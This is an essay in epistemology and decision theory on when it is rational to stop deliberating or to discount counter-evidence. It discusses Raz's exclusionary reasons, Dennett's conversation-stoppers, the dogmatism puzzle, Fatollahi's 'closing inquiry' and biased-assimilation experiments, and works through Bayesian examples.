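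This also deals with the regress. A person faces only the levels at which she can make choices, which may be just the lowest few. Each is a separate problem, so she can solve one without first solving the others. Sometimes she should do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation, for example, would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. She also doesn't need a theory of her own thinking, because a feeling that an answer came too easily may be enough to make her check it.

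Thorstad's solution seems the best of these because it explains how a person can be right to stop without first proving that she should. It is less helpful to someone wondering whether to stop, since the answer depends on expected utilities she may not know. It also leads him to the uncomfortable conclusion that a mother can divide her attention rationally and still borrow irrationally. In his example, she is so occupied with work, food and her children's schooling that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and the family loses its home. He softens this by arguing that in most contexts how someone decided deserves at least as much emphasis as what she did, so it could be unfair to leave her homeless.

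People who are unsure which moral principles are correct face a related regress. They could follow a second principle about what to do when unsure, but they might be unsure about that one too. *Metanormative regress* (2024) defends the view that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe. Thorstad's standards similarly apply to the official even if she has never thought about them.

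Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen apply the separation of levels to a larger problem in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020). Almost anything a person does could have enormous effects on the distant future, and she usually has no idea what they will be. If she had to take them into account, she might be unable to decide anything, or have to do an absurd amount of research before choosing how to spend an afternoon. Thorstad and Mogensen answer that it can be rational to decide by simple methods that ignore long-term effects, even if those effects matter more than everything the methods consider. Trying to include them would often add a great deal of work without improving the decision. This reason doesn't apply when someone can predict a long-term effect fairly well, as a person burying nuclear waste can.

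### The tired investor

A person can avoid repeating these calculations by adopting a rule that settles in advance what she will leave out. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how a rule might do this. Himma (2024) quotes Raz's main example in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*. A friend offers Ann a complicated investment, and the offer ends at midnight. It may be very good, but some facts may make it a bad bargain. Ann has had a long and upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment. Her friend says that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann agrees, but says she is rejecting it because she has a reason not to act on the merits at all, not because the reasons against it are stronger.

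Raz called this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Ordinary reasons for and against an action are first-order reasons, which are weighed against each other. An exclusionary reason is second-order because it concerns first-order reasons, and it isn't weighed against them. Ann's tiredness isn't a defect in the investment, so it doesn't count against investing in the way that the fees and the risks do.

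Another of Raz's examples shows the difference more clearly. Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when they make decisions about his education. He now has to choose between a state school and an expensive private one. If he pays the fees, he can't give up his job to write a book. Suppose the son's interests count 5 for the private school and 3 for the state school, and Colin's wish to write the book adds 4 for the state school. If all the reasons count, the state school wins by 7 to 5. If the promise excludes his wish to write, the private school wins by 5 to 3, even though the wish is as strong as ever.

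Raz thought that a mandatory rule is normally both a first-order reason to do what the rule requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. He thought that orders, promises, laws and personal decisions all work this way.

Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, distinguishes three things such a reason could be: a reason not to think about the merits, a reason not to be moved by them, or something that stops them from counting towards what is right. Raz always meant that Ann should not be moved by the merits. He saw no objection to her going through the arguments for amusement, as long as she didn't trust her conclusion enough to act on it.

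Moore replies that someone who has made a decision has reason to avoid reopening it, and that nobody was worried about idle amusement. She may have reached the point where more thought isn't worthwhile, or she may have decided earlier because she expected to be a worse judge later, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens.

Both seem right, but about different cases. Someone who is short of time has a reason not to think about the merits, because thinking takes time. Someone who is tired, or easily taken in by clever memos, has a reason not to act on what she concludes. She can still read the memo if she is sure she won't change the decision afterwards. Otherwise, she has a reason not to read it either.

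### Whether the idea is needed

Himma argues that ordinary weighing of reasons can do everything exclusionary reasons are meant to do. Considering an offer is an act, with reasons for and against it. Ann can weigh these, find that she is too tired for it to be worthwhile, and decline. He treats Raz's other examples the same way. An order gives a soldier a very weighty reason to obey, which only something like a gross injustice can outweigh, and Colin's promise gives him a weighty reason to keep it. Raz's stories show that people could think in terms of exclusion without contradicting themselves, but not that anyone has to.

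The theory in the previous section supports Himma about Ann. Suppose she initially gives the offer a 30 per cent chance of being good, and that when tired she judges such offers correctly 60 per cent of the time. A favourable verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and she would need more than 2.3 to change her mind. Thinking it over this evening is therefore worth nothing, like the 80 per cent check for the official. If she followed her verdict anyway, she would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she simply declined.

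But Ann is too tired to do this calculation reliably. If she can't trust herself to assess the investment, she may also misjudge how tired she is, or how good the offer looks before she examines it. She would do better to have decided on a calmer day never to accept a complicated offer on the evening it expires. Ordinary weighing can justify this rule, so Himma may be right that there is no special kind of reason here. Excluding reasons is still useful, because it lets her do the weighing once, when she is good at it, instead of every time she gets an offer.

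Moore reaches a similar view of personal decisions. An arbitrator's ruling binds the two parties because they agreed to accept it, but people have no comparable power to bind themselves, even by vowing. Their past decisions are more like advice from an expert. A forecast of rain gives people a reason to believe that today is a bad day for a picnic, but it doesn't change what makes picnics good or bad. In the same way, someone's earlier decision gives her a reason to believe that she has already found the best option, and therefore a reason not to deliberate again. If she learns that she was drunk when she made the decision, that reason disappears.

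Heuer, in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, defends Raz by explaining that the reasons a rule excludes remain good reasons. A parent who keeps a promise like Colin's still bears the burden of paying the fees, and is lucky if the cheap school nearby also turns out to be the best one for the child. Raz even allowed that a person who adopts a rule to save labour, time or anxiety might misapply it and, by luck, do what all the reasons together supported.

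Heuer therefore keeps two standards. A person deciding what to do should go by the reasons their rule leaves in. The balance of all the reasons still matters, because it explains why they might regret the result or be glad of it. Likewise, setting an argument aside does not make it any weaker.

Heuer also suggests that ruling out some reasons makes people's actions easier to predict, a benefit separate from saving effort. If a colleague has promised to come to lunch, and the promise rules out tiredness or a better invitation as grounds for staying away, others can predict what he will do without knowing how tired he is or who else has invited him. The promise doesn't rule out every reason, so he may still go to an elderly relative who urgently needs his help.

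### When breaking the rule looks better

Raz originally said that exclusionary reasons always prevail over the first-order reasons they exclude. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, illustrates what this implies. Suppose someone will pay you $100 if you don't do anything today out of concern for other people's welfare. The offer gives you an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. You then pass a pond where a child is drowning, and only concern for the child could move you to jump in. If exclusionary reasons always prevailed, you would have to let the child drown.

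Kiesewetter concludes that a reason doesn't become more important by being about other reasons. A person should satisfy both reasons if she can, and follow the weightier one if she can't. For example, Colin might wrongly believe that the state school is better for his son, choose it for that reason, and so keep his promise while also doing what all his reasons supported. Raz agreed about such cases in his last paper on the subject. Saving an hour's thought can therefore justify ignoring an argument only when what the argument might show is not too important.

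Critics of rules make this point more generally. They say that if someone can see that breaking a rule would be better this time, keeping it is irrational, a form of rule worship. This is clearly right when she really can see it, because the rule was meant to save her an inquiry, and she doesn't need one if the answer is obvious.

Exceptions to a rule are often less obvious than they look. Suppose that a rule gives the right result in 95 cases out of 100. A person who breaks it whenever it seems wrong notices 4 of the 5 real exceptions, but also mistakenly sees exceptions in 10 of the other 95 cases. She gets 89 cases right, 6 fewer than if she had always followed the rule. If she broke it only in glaring cases, she might catch 2 of the real exceptions and make 1 mistake, and get 96 right. Of these three policies, the best is to break the rule only in glaring cases.

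Thorstad evaluates a policy separately from the decisions it leads to. Such a policy may be the best one the person could have, but it will still lead her to do the wrong thing in the 3 exceptions she doesn't catch, and she shouldn't pretend afterwards that those were good decisions.

### Mill's navigator

In 1861 John Stuart Mill answered the complaint that no one has time, before acting, to calculate how each action would affect the general happiness. He wrote that nobody denies that navigation is based on astronomy just because sailors can't stop to calculate the Nautical Almanac, the annual book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Sailors go to sea with the calculations already done. Mill thought people likewise set out in life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

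Dennett thinks the comparison is misleading for three reasons. No ethical theory is as widely accepted as astronomy, no one has a workable procedure for calculating the right action, and no one has derived the everyday rules from a theory, though people have guessed that a theory would support them.

Dennett compares ethics to an imaginary weather bureau whose perfect method takes a month to predict tomorrow's weather. The forecasters never use it. They look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and take a vote, and their record is pretty good. Dennett says ethics is in a worse position, because meteorologists at least agree on the theory they don't have time to use.

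The forecasters also differ in that they find out the next day whether they were right, while someone judging an action by its results may never find out. Dennett's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Seven years later, he thought no one could yet say whether it had been a good or a bad thing, and he doubted that waiting longer would settle it. Chess players partly solve this problem by looking a few moves past any exchange of pieces, until the position is quiet, but he saw no equivalent in life that anyone should rely on. A person who ignores most of the arguments sent to her is often in the same position, since she seldom learns which of them were sound. To find out how well her rule works, she has to examine a few of the arguments she would skip under it.

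### Conversation-stoppers

Dennett asks how a group of intelligent colleagues could ever stop talking. A department needs people who raise the right considerations quickly, and it helps if they have different preoccupations, but then each will want to be heard. The group needs a way to end a discussion regardless of what anyone is saying. A magic word could stop a computer program, but thoughtful people would ask why they should obey it. Whatever stops them has to appeal to their reason while discouraging them from reasoning further.

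His examples of these conversation-stoppers include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise." A determined philosopher could question either, but usually no one does, and the meeting moves on.

Dennett argues that a group can't demand a justification for every rule, because each justification would need another and the regress would never end. He also thinks no rule should be permanently beyond question. He therefore expects only temporary compromises, in which people surround their conversation-stoppers with supporting dogma that wouldn't survive a long examination. He concedes that this is rule worship of a sort, but he thinks beings like us can't do without rules, even though they only partly work.

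Thinking can also do harm when it takes almost no time. Dennett borrows a case from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button and ten minutes to decide whether to push it. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who didn't push get nothing. Obviously, nobody should push, but a classmate who wonders whether all the others find this obvious has a reason to push and take the guaranteed $100.

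If she thinks that each of the other 19 independently has a probability q of not pushing, her expected payoff from not pushing is

1,000 × q¹⁹

At q = 0.95 this is about $377, and she should leave the button alone. At q = 0.88 it is about $88, and she should push. The switch comes at about 0.886, so she should push even if she thinks each of the others has only an 11 or 12 per cent chance of pushing. The others can do the same sum and may be wondering about her, which is a reason to lower q further. Hofstadter thought that a group of amiable slowpokes might do better than a group of logicians.

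Dennett takes this to show the appeal of a little unquestioning dogmatism, but the case only partly supports him. Dogmatism helps here because everyone gains if everyone keeps to the same obvious choice. It would not help a group whose obvious choice was wrong. A phrase that ends discussion whatever anyone is saying, such as "We settled that last year", can save a committee from a pointless discussion, but it can just as easily stop the committee from correcting a mistake.

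### Presumptions

Some rules for ending deliberation include a way to reopen it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed such rules, called presumptions, in *On Presumption* (1983). A presumption has the form: given P, proceed as if Q were true, unless or until you have sufficient reason to believe that it isn't. The presumption of innocence is a familiar example. Presumptions guide people who have to act but can't settle whether Q is true. People can follow a presumption without believing Q, so a juror can presume innocence while privately suspecting the defendant.

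Ullmann-Margalit describes several ways to justify a rule that, given P, we presume Q and not its opposite. Q may usually be true when P is. One mistake may be much worse than the other, as convicting an innocent person is commonly thought worse than acquitting a guilty one. Or the presumption may be convenient to apply. These justifications can favor opposite presumptions, so it helps to know which one supports a given rule. Someone who presumes that unsolicited proofs of famous theorems are wrong is relying on how often such proofs fail, and should change her practice if they start to succeed. But if she presumes innocence because wrongful convictions are so harmful, she need not stop just because the police have become better at arresting the guilty.

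The official can skip the memo by presuming that the present policy is sound until she has sufficient reason to doubt it. But the memo may contain such a reason, and the presumption doesn't specify how hard she should look for one. If she never looks, her presumption will in practice be as closed to contrary reasons as a dogma.

### Plans and how often to reconsider them

Like rules, plans leave some reasons out. Moore cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that no one could function if everything were open to a new decision at every moment. People have to treat most of their decisions as settled, at least for the time being, and make other decisions around them. Moore's example of someone who lost this ability is Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century patient who survived an iron bar through the front of his brain. His doctor reported that Gage had carried out his plans persistently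 before the accident, but afterwards made many plans and dropped each almost at once for another.

In Bratman's account, a plan acts as a filter on options. Someone who plans to spend the afternoon in the library declines an invitation to the cinema because she can't do both, without weighing one against the other. This saves her effort, but she will sometimes miss a film she would have preferred. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack added an override that lets her consider some options that conflict with the plan, such as leaving if the library is on fire.

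The override can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. To study how such settings perform, Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld, which they described in 1990. A simulated robot moves around a grid of tiles, obstacles and holes, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear while it plans, so it can miss chances to score. The experimenter can change how fast the world changes and how readily the robot reconsiders what it is doing.

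In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared degrees of commitment in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which agents score points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Their bold agents carried out each plan to the end before making another, while their cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents scored a larger share of the available points when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they abandoned hopeless plans and noticed new opportunities. Agents that otherwise kept to their plans also did better if they replanned when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

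These are results about pushing tiles around a grid, and the exact point at which caution starts to pay means nothing outside it. But a simple calculation shows why the pattern should be more general. Suppose that an organization reviews a policy every T weeks. Each review costs c. On average, something happens λ times a week that makes the policy wrong, and every week spent on a wrong policy costs h. Such an event will wait T/2 weeks, on average, for the next review. As long as these events are rare compared with the reviews, the weekly cost is roughly

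c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If c and h are both 1 and the policy goes wrong about once in 50 weeks, the best interval is 10 weeks. If it goes wrong four times as often, the best interval is 5 weeks. The organization should therefore reconsider more often as the world changes faster, but not in proportion.

An override can do much better than a timetable. With one event every 50 weeks, reviewing every 10 weeks costs about 0.2 a week. If an alarm rang whenever the policy went wrong, and the organization reviewed the policy only then, the cost would fall to 0.02, or to 0.1 if four out of five alarms were false. The alarm remains an improvement as long as more than one in ten alarms are real.

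This depends on the alarm being easy to notice. A robot can see that a hole has disappeared, and a reader in the library can smell smoke. Such signs are harder to find for arguments. Before reading a memo, the official may be unable to tell whether it refutes the policy.

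## Setting aside counter-evidence because one is already confident

The official may not be able to tell whether the memo refutes her policy, but she can see which side it supports. If she is already confident that A is better than B, she may think her confidence is reason enough not to read the memo. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this reasoning into a puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman published the first discussion of it in 1973.

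### The dogmatism puzzle

The official could reason like this:

- I know that A is better than B.
- If A is better, any evidence that B is better supports something false, so it is misleading.
- I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
- Therefore, I should ignore any evidence that B is better.

Every step looks acceptable, and she could reason the same way about anything else she knows. But the conclusion would let her keep all her beliefs, whatever evidence she came across.

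Harman answered that new evidence can change what a person knows. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), restates the answer in terms of justified belief. Before the official reads anything, she is justified in believing that A is better, and therefore that any evidence for B would mislead her. After she reads a strong report favouring B, she may no longer be justified in believing that A is better. If so, she has also lost her reason for calling the report misleading.

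Kelly credits Roy Sorensen with developing this answer in 1988. Sorensen calls what the official has "junk knowledge". She knows that if she comes across evidence for B, it will be misleading, but she can't use this knowledge when she comes across some, because doing so weakens her reason for accepting the "if" statement. Similarly, someone who has just locked her bicycle in the shed may know that if she finds an empty shed, she has opened the wrong one. But if she does find one, she ought to wonder whether someone has stolen the bicycle.

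The same holds for degrees of belief. If the analyst, who is 80 per cent accurate, reports that B is better, the official's credence in A should fall from 0.9 to 0.69. Her credence that his report is misleading should also be 0.69, because the report is misleading if A is better. She may therefore think he is probably wrong, but she reached 0.69 by giving his report its full weight. If she then discards the report because it is probably wrong, and goes back to 0.9, she is counting her original confidence twice.

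Kelly's own objection is that the dogmatist's beliefs depend on the order in which her evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree, and she first consults the one whose office is nearer her home. She believes him, concludes that any contrary evidence is misleading, and dismisses the other authority. If she had lived nearer the other office, she would have heard the same two opinions and ended up believing the opposite. Kelly appeals to the commutativity of evidence, the principle that the order in which someone acquires her evidence does not affect what it is reasonable for her to believe. An agent who updates by conditionalization satisfies this principle here, because two opposite reports of equal strength cancel out in either order.

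Harman's answer applies only once someone has the evidence. Kelly quotes a story from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no expert in economics, so fallacious arguments might deceive him, and that he admitted free trade was the true doctrine. If Peirce doesn't read the newspaper, he keeps his justification for thinking that it would mislead him.

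Good's theorem implies that Peirce can't expect to end up worse off by reading the newspaper if reading it takes no time, effort or money and he will respond to it correctly. His friend doubted that he would respond correctly, which is the exception Neth described. Someone who trusts her own judgment needs a different reason not to read it, and the obvious one is that reading takes time.

### Evidence that would change little

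Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, defends ignoring counter-evidence for this reason, a practice he calls closing inquiry. A person who has closed inquiry on a question discounts evidence about it, with little or no scrutiny, unless the evidence is strong enough to reopen the question. Kripke's dogmatist would never reopen it. The dogmatist says that the evidence must be misleading, whereas someone who closes inquiry says that it would hardly change her view even if it were sound.

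In Fatollahi's example, a newspaper with strong political leanings reports that people who share its politics held a peaceful protest. A reader may suspect that the newspaper played down violence. How much effort the report deserves depends partly on how likely it is to be sound and partly on how much she would have to change her mind if it were.

Bayes's theorem gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

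new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence that favours a belief by 4 to 1 has a likelihood ratio of 4, and equally strong evidence against it has a ratio of 1/4. At a credence of 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, so the contrary evidence reduces them to 2.25 to 1, which is a credence of 0.69.

| Credence before | After evidence 4 to 1 against | After evidence 4 to 1 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
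| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

The contrary evidence has its largest effect on someone whose credence starts at two-thirds. In general, evidence with a likelihood ratio of L moves a credence furthest when it starts at 1/(1 + √L). Above that point, the more confident a person is, the less the evidence moves her. Fatollahi's case for closing inquiry is that at 0.99 the contrary evidence moves her by only 0.03, so she may reasonably decide that checking it isn't worth an afternoon.

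The table also supports differential scrutiny. At a credence of 0.9, the contrary evidence would lower her credence by 0.21, while the supporting evidence would raise it by only 0.07. If she has time to check only one, she has more to learn from checking the contrary evidence. At 0.5 the two effects are equal, so she has no such reason to check one rather than the other.

Fatollahi illustrates both practices with a factory whose coins each land tails either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. You have one of its coins and think it favours tails. Two equally trustworthy friends say they have each tossed it a thousand times. One reports 80 per cent tails and the other 80 per cent heads, and both have video of their tosses. If you are fairly confident that the coin favours tails, you should spend more time on the second friend's video. But if you have already tossed the coin a million times yourself,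 you needn't watch either video.

Justin Dallmann similarly argued in 2017 that a person can often expect to have more accurate credences if she doesn't update on new evidence about questions she has already studied thoroughly.

A small change in credence can still matter a great deal, though. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 quadruples the chance of being wrong. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that a bridge is safe, and who would close it if the risk rose above 2 per cent, can't ignore evidence that would raise the risk to 4 per cent. Fatollahi accepts that the importance of evidence depends on more than how much it would change a person's credence. He points out that a person who learns she has cancer has much more reason to care about evidence on treatments, though it would change her beliefs no more than before. Closing inquiry is therefore safest when no likely change in credence would alter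 what the person does.

### When small items add up

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in a claim and encounters ten independent pieces of evidence, each counting against it by 1.5 to 1. Any one of them alone would lower her credence only to 0.985, so she discards each in turn and remains at 0.99. Together, though, they count against the claim by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and taking them all into account would have lowered her credence to about 0.63. Two more such pieces would have lowered it below one half.

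Fatollahi replies that the effect of closing inquiry doesn't accumulate in this way, because a person ought to reopen the question as soon as the evidence against her belief is strong. He means that she should set pieces of counter-evidence aside but need not forget them, so she can notice when together they have become too strong to ignore.

This reply works only if she keeps some kind of count. For example, she could set a reopening condition, a stated circumstance in which she will examine what she set aside. She could resolve to reopen the question when the items in her file would together lower her confidence below 0.95, which would happen at the fifth item. She doesn't have to examine each item, but she has to record whether it supports or opposes her view and roughly how strong it looks. She must count supporting items too, or she will reopen questions for no reason. She also has to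 notice when items are not independent, since ten articles about one study provide little more evidence than one article.

Fatollahi concedes that closing inquiry makes the order of evidence matter in the short run. Someone who meets the contrary items first may not yet be confident enough to discard them, and would then end up less sure than someone who meets them last. He also thinks that discarding two equally strong items, one on each side, favours the existing belief, because the contrary item would have moved it further. But the two items would have cancelled out, taking a belief held at 0.9 down to 0.69 and then back to 0.9. The bias arises when most of the discarded evidence is on one side, which is likely if the belief is false.

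A person may also never receive enough evidence to reopen the question, because she stops looking for it once she closes inquiry. An anonymous reviewer raised this problem with Fatollahi, using an example from colonial history. Many Europeans believed that the people their countries ruled were happy, stupid and well treated. Those who lived in Europe had little evidence against this and didn't look for more. They eventually reconsidered, but it took a long time, and terrible things happened in the meantime.

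Fatollahi answers that these people had no right to close inquiry, because nobody should close inquiry on a question with very little evidence. He adds that they had a moral duty to investigate, since their beliefs affected how others were treated. Both points are right, but much of the problem remains. An overconfident person doesn't realize that her evidence is thin, so she can apply his rule conscientiously and still go wrong, as did the official whose credence was 0.9 when it should have been 0.6. The duty to investigate is more useful because it depends on who would suffer if the belief were false, and she can often tell that without knowing whether the belief is false.

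Forgetting is a more ordinary danger. Harman advised people to remember their important conclusions and not to clutter their memories with every step that led to them. Fatollahi thinks this advice is sensible by itself but worrying when combined with closing inquiry. Suppose the person in the example can remember only the last three contrary items. They could lower her confidence from 0.99 only to 0.967, so it would never fall to her threshold of 0.95, even if a thousand items arrived. The danger is greatest when evidence comes in slowly or she forgets it quickly. Fatollahi says that she should then try harder to remember the counter-evidence she has discounted, and be less confident in beliefs that her forgetting may have protected. An organization can easily keep a file of the counter-evidence it has discounted.

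### The death penalty experiment

The best-known study of differential scrutiny is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers chose 24 who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't.

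The students first saw a card with a study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and some criticisms of it, rated its quality, explained their ratings in writing, and said again how much their views had changed. Then they did the same for the other study. The researchers varied which result came first and which research method went with it.

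| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty after both | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group thought that the study on its own side was better. When the students had seen only the results, each study moved both groups in the direction of its finding. But after reading the details and criticisms of both studies, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than at the start, and opponents said they were more against it.

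Later researchers have confirmed the first finding more clearly than the second. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found that people substantially favoured essays on their own side. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people sometimes move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

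Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original experiment online with 118 people and got the same pattern. But in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* they dispute what it shows, because participants estimated how much their own views had changed and all of them had seen evidence on both sides. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger version with 686 people, randomly assigning the mix of studies each person saw. According to the article's corrected figures, published in its *Errata*, seeing two studies that found deterrence instead of two that found none would move supporters about 0.68 points and opponents about 0.23 points towards the death penalty. The effects on opponents were too small to distinguish from zero, but neither group moved away from the evidence.

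Two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, also showed no sign of a backlash. Guess and Coppock point out that an average could hide a few people who reacted against the evidence. Even so, such reactions can't be common. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections made people more convinced of the error.

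The students could have rated the studies as they did without being unfair. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks that studies of this kind get the right answer 80 per cent of the time. After reading one that finds no deterrence, she should think it 69 per cent likely that the study is wrong. If it had found deterrence, she should have thought it only 3 per cent likely. She therefore has good reason to rate the two results differently. Lord and colleagues took a similar view of the ratings. They mainly criticized the students for then using evidence they had judged in the light of their beliefs to strengthen those same beliefs. Kelly objects to the ratings too. He argues that if prior belief makes a reader give contrary studies less weight, her final view will again depend on which studies she saw first. That is true if she discounts a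 study because she thinks it is probably wrong, but not if she gives it full weight and then concludes that it is probably wrong.

### Whether unequal scrutiny can be fair

Kelly thinks that greater scrutiny of contrary evidence can be reasonable in itself. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*. Both are sure that human beings have no immortal souls when Socrates offers an argument that they do. The first says that the argument must have a flaw because its conclusion is false. The second also assumes there is a flaw, but this leads him to search until he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed the flaw if he had been open-minded, but it is real, and his reason for rejecting the argument is as good as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it.

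People's beliefs also affect whether they look for other explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Someone who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and may not look for another. A sceptic is more likely to look, and might find that the first state is richer or has an older population. If that alternative is plausible, she should give the figures less weight as evidence for deterrence than someone who hasn't thought of it.

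This is how Kelly reconciles unequal scrutiny with his principle about order. Two people can have the same data but different evidence, if evidence includes the explanations they have thought of. The order in which they encountered the data may have influenced which explanations they thought of, but what each should now believe depends only on the data and explanations she now has. He adds that scientists also work harder to explain anomalies than to find new explanations for results their theory already predicts, and few people think them unreasonable for it.

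Searching for flaws in contrary evidence can also weaken a belief. Fatollahi points out that the harder someone has looked for a way to explain the evidence, the more it counts against her belief if she fails. Suppose that after a quick reading, she gives a contrary study a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 against her belief, which lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.69. If she then searches the study thoroughly and finds a fatal flaw, it counts for nothing and she returns to 0.9. If she finds none, the ratio might rise to 8 to 1, and her credence would fall to 0.53. For these figures to be consistent, she must expect to find a flaw about 44 per cent of the time. Her expected credence after the search is then still 0.69, so she can't expect an honest search to strengthen her belief.

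Sometimes the search produces new support. When astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams worked out that an unknown planet could be responsible. The discovery of Neptune turned the problem into one of the theory's greatest successes. But a person who needs a different excuse for each new anomaly will end up with a view much more complicated than its rivals, and Fatollahi thinks that person should give it up at some point.

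According to Westfall's *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous* (2024), Emily McWilliams argues that Kelly is too lenient about the evidence that gets less scrutiny. Suppose the supporting study has a flaw that the reader would notice if she thought a little more, but she misses it because she likes the conclusion. McWilliams calls the flaw a motivated defeater and counts it as part of the reader's evidence, even unnoticed. On this view, the study doesn't justify the reader's increased confidence. If it did, she could justifiably become very sure of something through repeated "shallow consideration of bad evidence".

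Westfall replies that somebody who thought for long enough would find any flaw, however subtle. If all such flaws counted, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything on the strength of a study. He proposes a minimum level of scrutiny for all evidence, though he admits that he doesn't know where to set it. Above that level, he thinks it would be foolish to scrutinize all evidence equally. If a friend you know to be kind does something kind, you shouldn't spend hours considering other explanations. If she seems to do something cruel, it makes sense to look more closely, because you are more likely to have misunderstood.

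Unlike Kelly, Westfall accepts that the order of evidence will then affect what a person with limited time should believe. He thinks the principle about order applies to ideal thinkers, and that for the rest of us, following it when that means using our time badly would be a kind of rule worship. McWilliams later took a different approach, arguing in *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* (2021) that beliefs people form in this way do not count as unjustified under evidentialism, the theory that a person's evidence determines what she is justified in believing. She takes this as some reason to doubt that the theory is complete.

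Much of the disagreement disappears if the reader gives each study only the weight that her reading of it justifies. In the example above, a study she has skimmed has a ratio of 4 to 1, and one she has searched without finding a flaw has a ratio of 8 to 1. She may skim the studies that support her view if she counts them at 4 to 1. This also partly answers McWilliams's worry about repetition, because a reader who has skimmed ten supporting studies of the same type should suspect that they share a flaw.

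The scrutiny must also be genuine. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, a conference abstract, distinguishes scrutiny that could lower someone's confidence from scrutiny done for show by someone who has already decided. The second kind is no better than dogmatism, because that person knows before starting which studies they will reject.

Kelly thinks that people who learn about these habits should become less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from them. He compares them to someone who has heard about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. She is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until she finds out what the acquaintance has been doing, but after that she should think less badly of him. Westfall denies that knowing about the process always requires becoming less confident. Kelly seems right about anyone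 who can't remember how carefully she read the evidence on her own side, which must include most people with long-held opinions.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Sometimes a person examines a contrary argument and can't find anything wrong with it. Kelly grants that Zeno's contemporaries were right to reject his conclusion that nothing moves, even if they couldn't say where his argument failed. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), extends this to some controversial questions. He argues that someone can know an argument is misleading even after she has spent time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find the flaw.

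His reason is that apparently flawless arguments for false conclusions are not very surprising, especially to an amateur. Suppose a novice can find no flaw in 90 per cent of the arguments she meets for true conclusions and 60 per cent of those for false ones. For an expert, the figures are 90 and 9 per cent. An argument that seems flawless then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the novice and 10 for the expert. If both start with a credence of 0.95 that its conclusion is false, the novice should fall to 0.93 and the expert to 0.66. Fantl accepts the odd consequence that being less skilled can make it easier to keep one's knowledge.

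He then argues that someone who knows an argument is misleading normally shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, because that would mean being willing to let it persuade her. Often she shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either. If she admits that nothing will change her mind, the discussion will probably achieve little, and if she hides this, she is manipulating the other person.

The review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that amateurs rely on experts more than Fantl admits. The logician Graham Priest has argued that some contradictions are true. An amateur who can't find a flaw in his argument may still know that he is wrong, but according to the review, this is because she has reason to think that most expert logicians do see one. The review holds that if she had no idea what they thought, she would no longer know that Priest is wrong.

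Lack of skill also weakens a person's reasons for her original belief. If the novice had come to her view through an argument of the same kind, that argument would also have had a ratio of only 1.5, enough to take her from 0.5 to 0.6 but not to 0.95. Fantl replies that she may be an amateur about the methods used in the counter-argument but not about her original evidence. This is plausible for Zeno, since everyone is good at seeing things move. It is less plausible for climate science, where the evidence a layperson understands may be small and unrepresentative, and her confidence has to come from what the experts believe.

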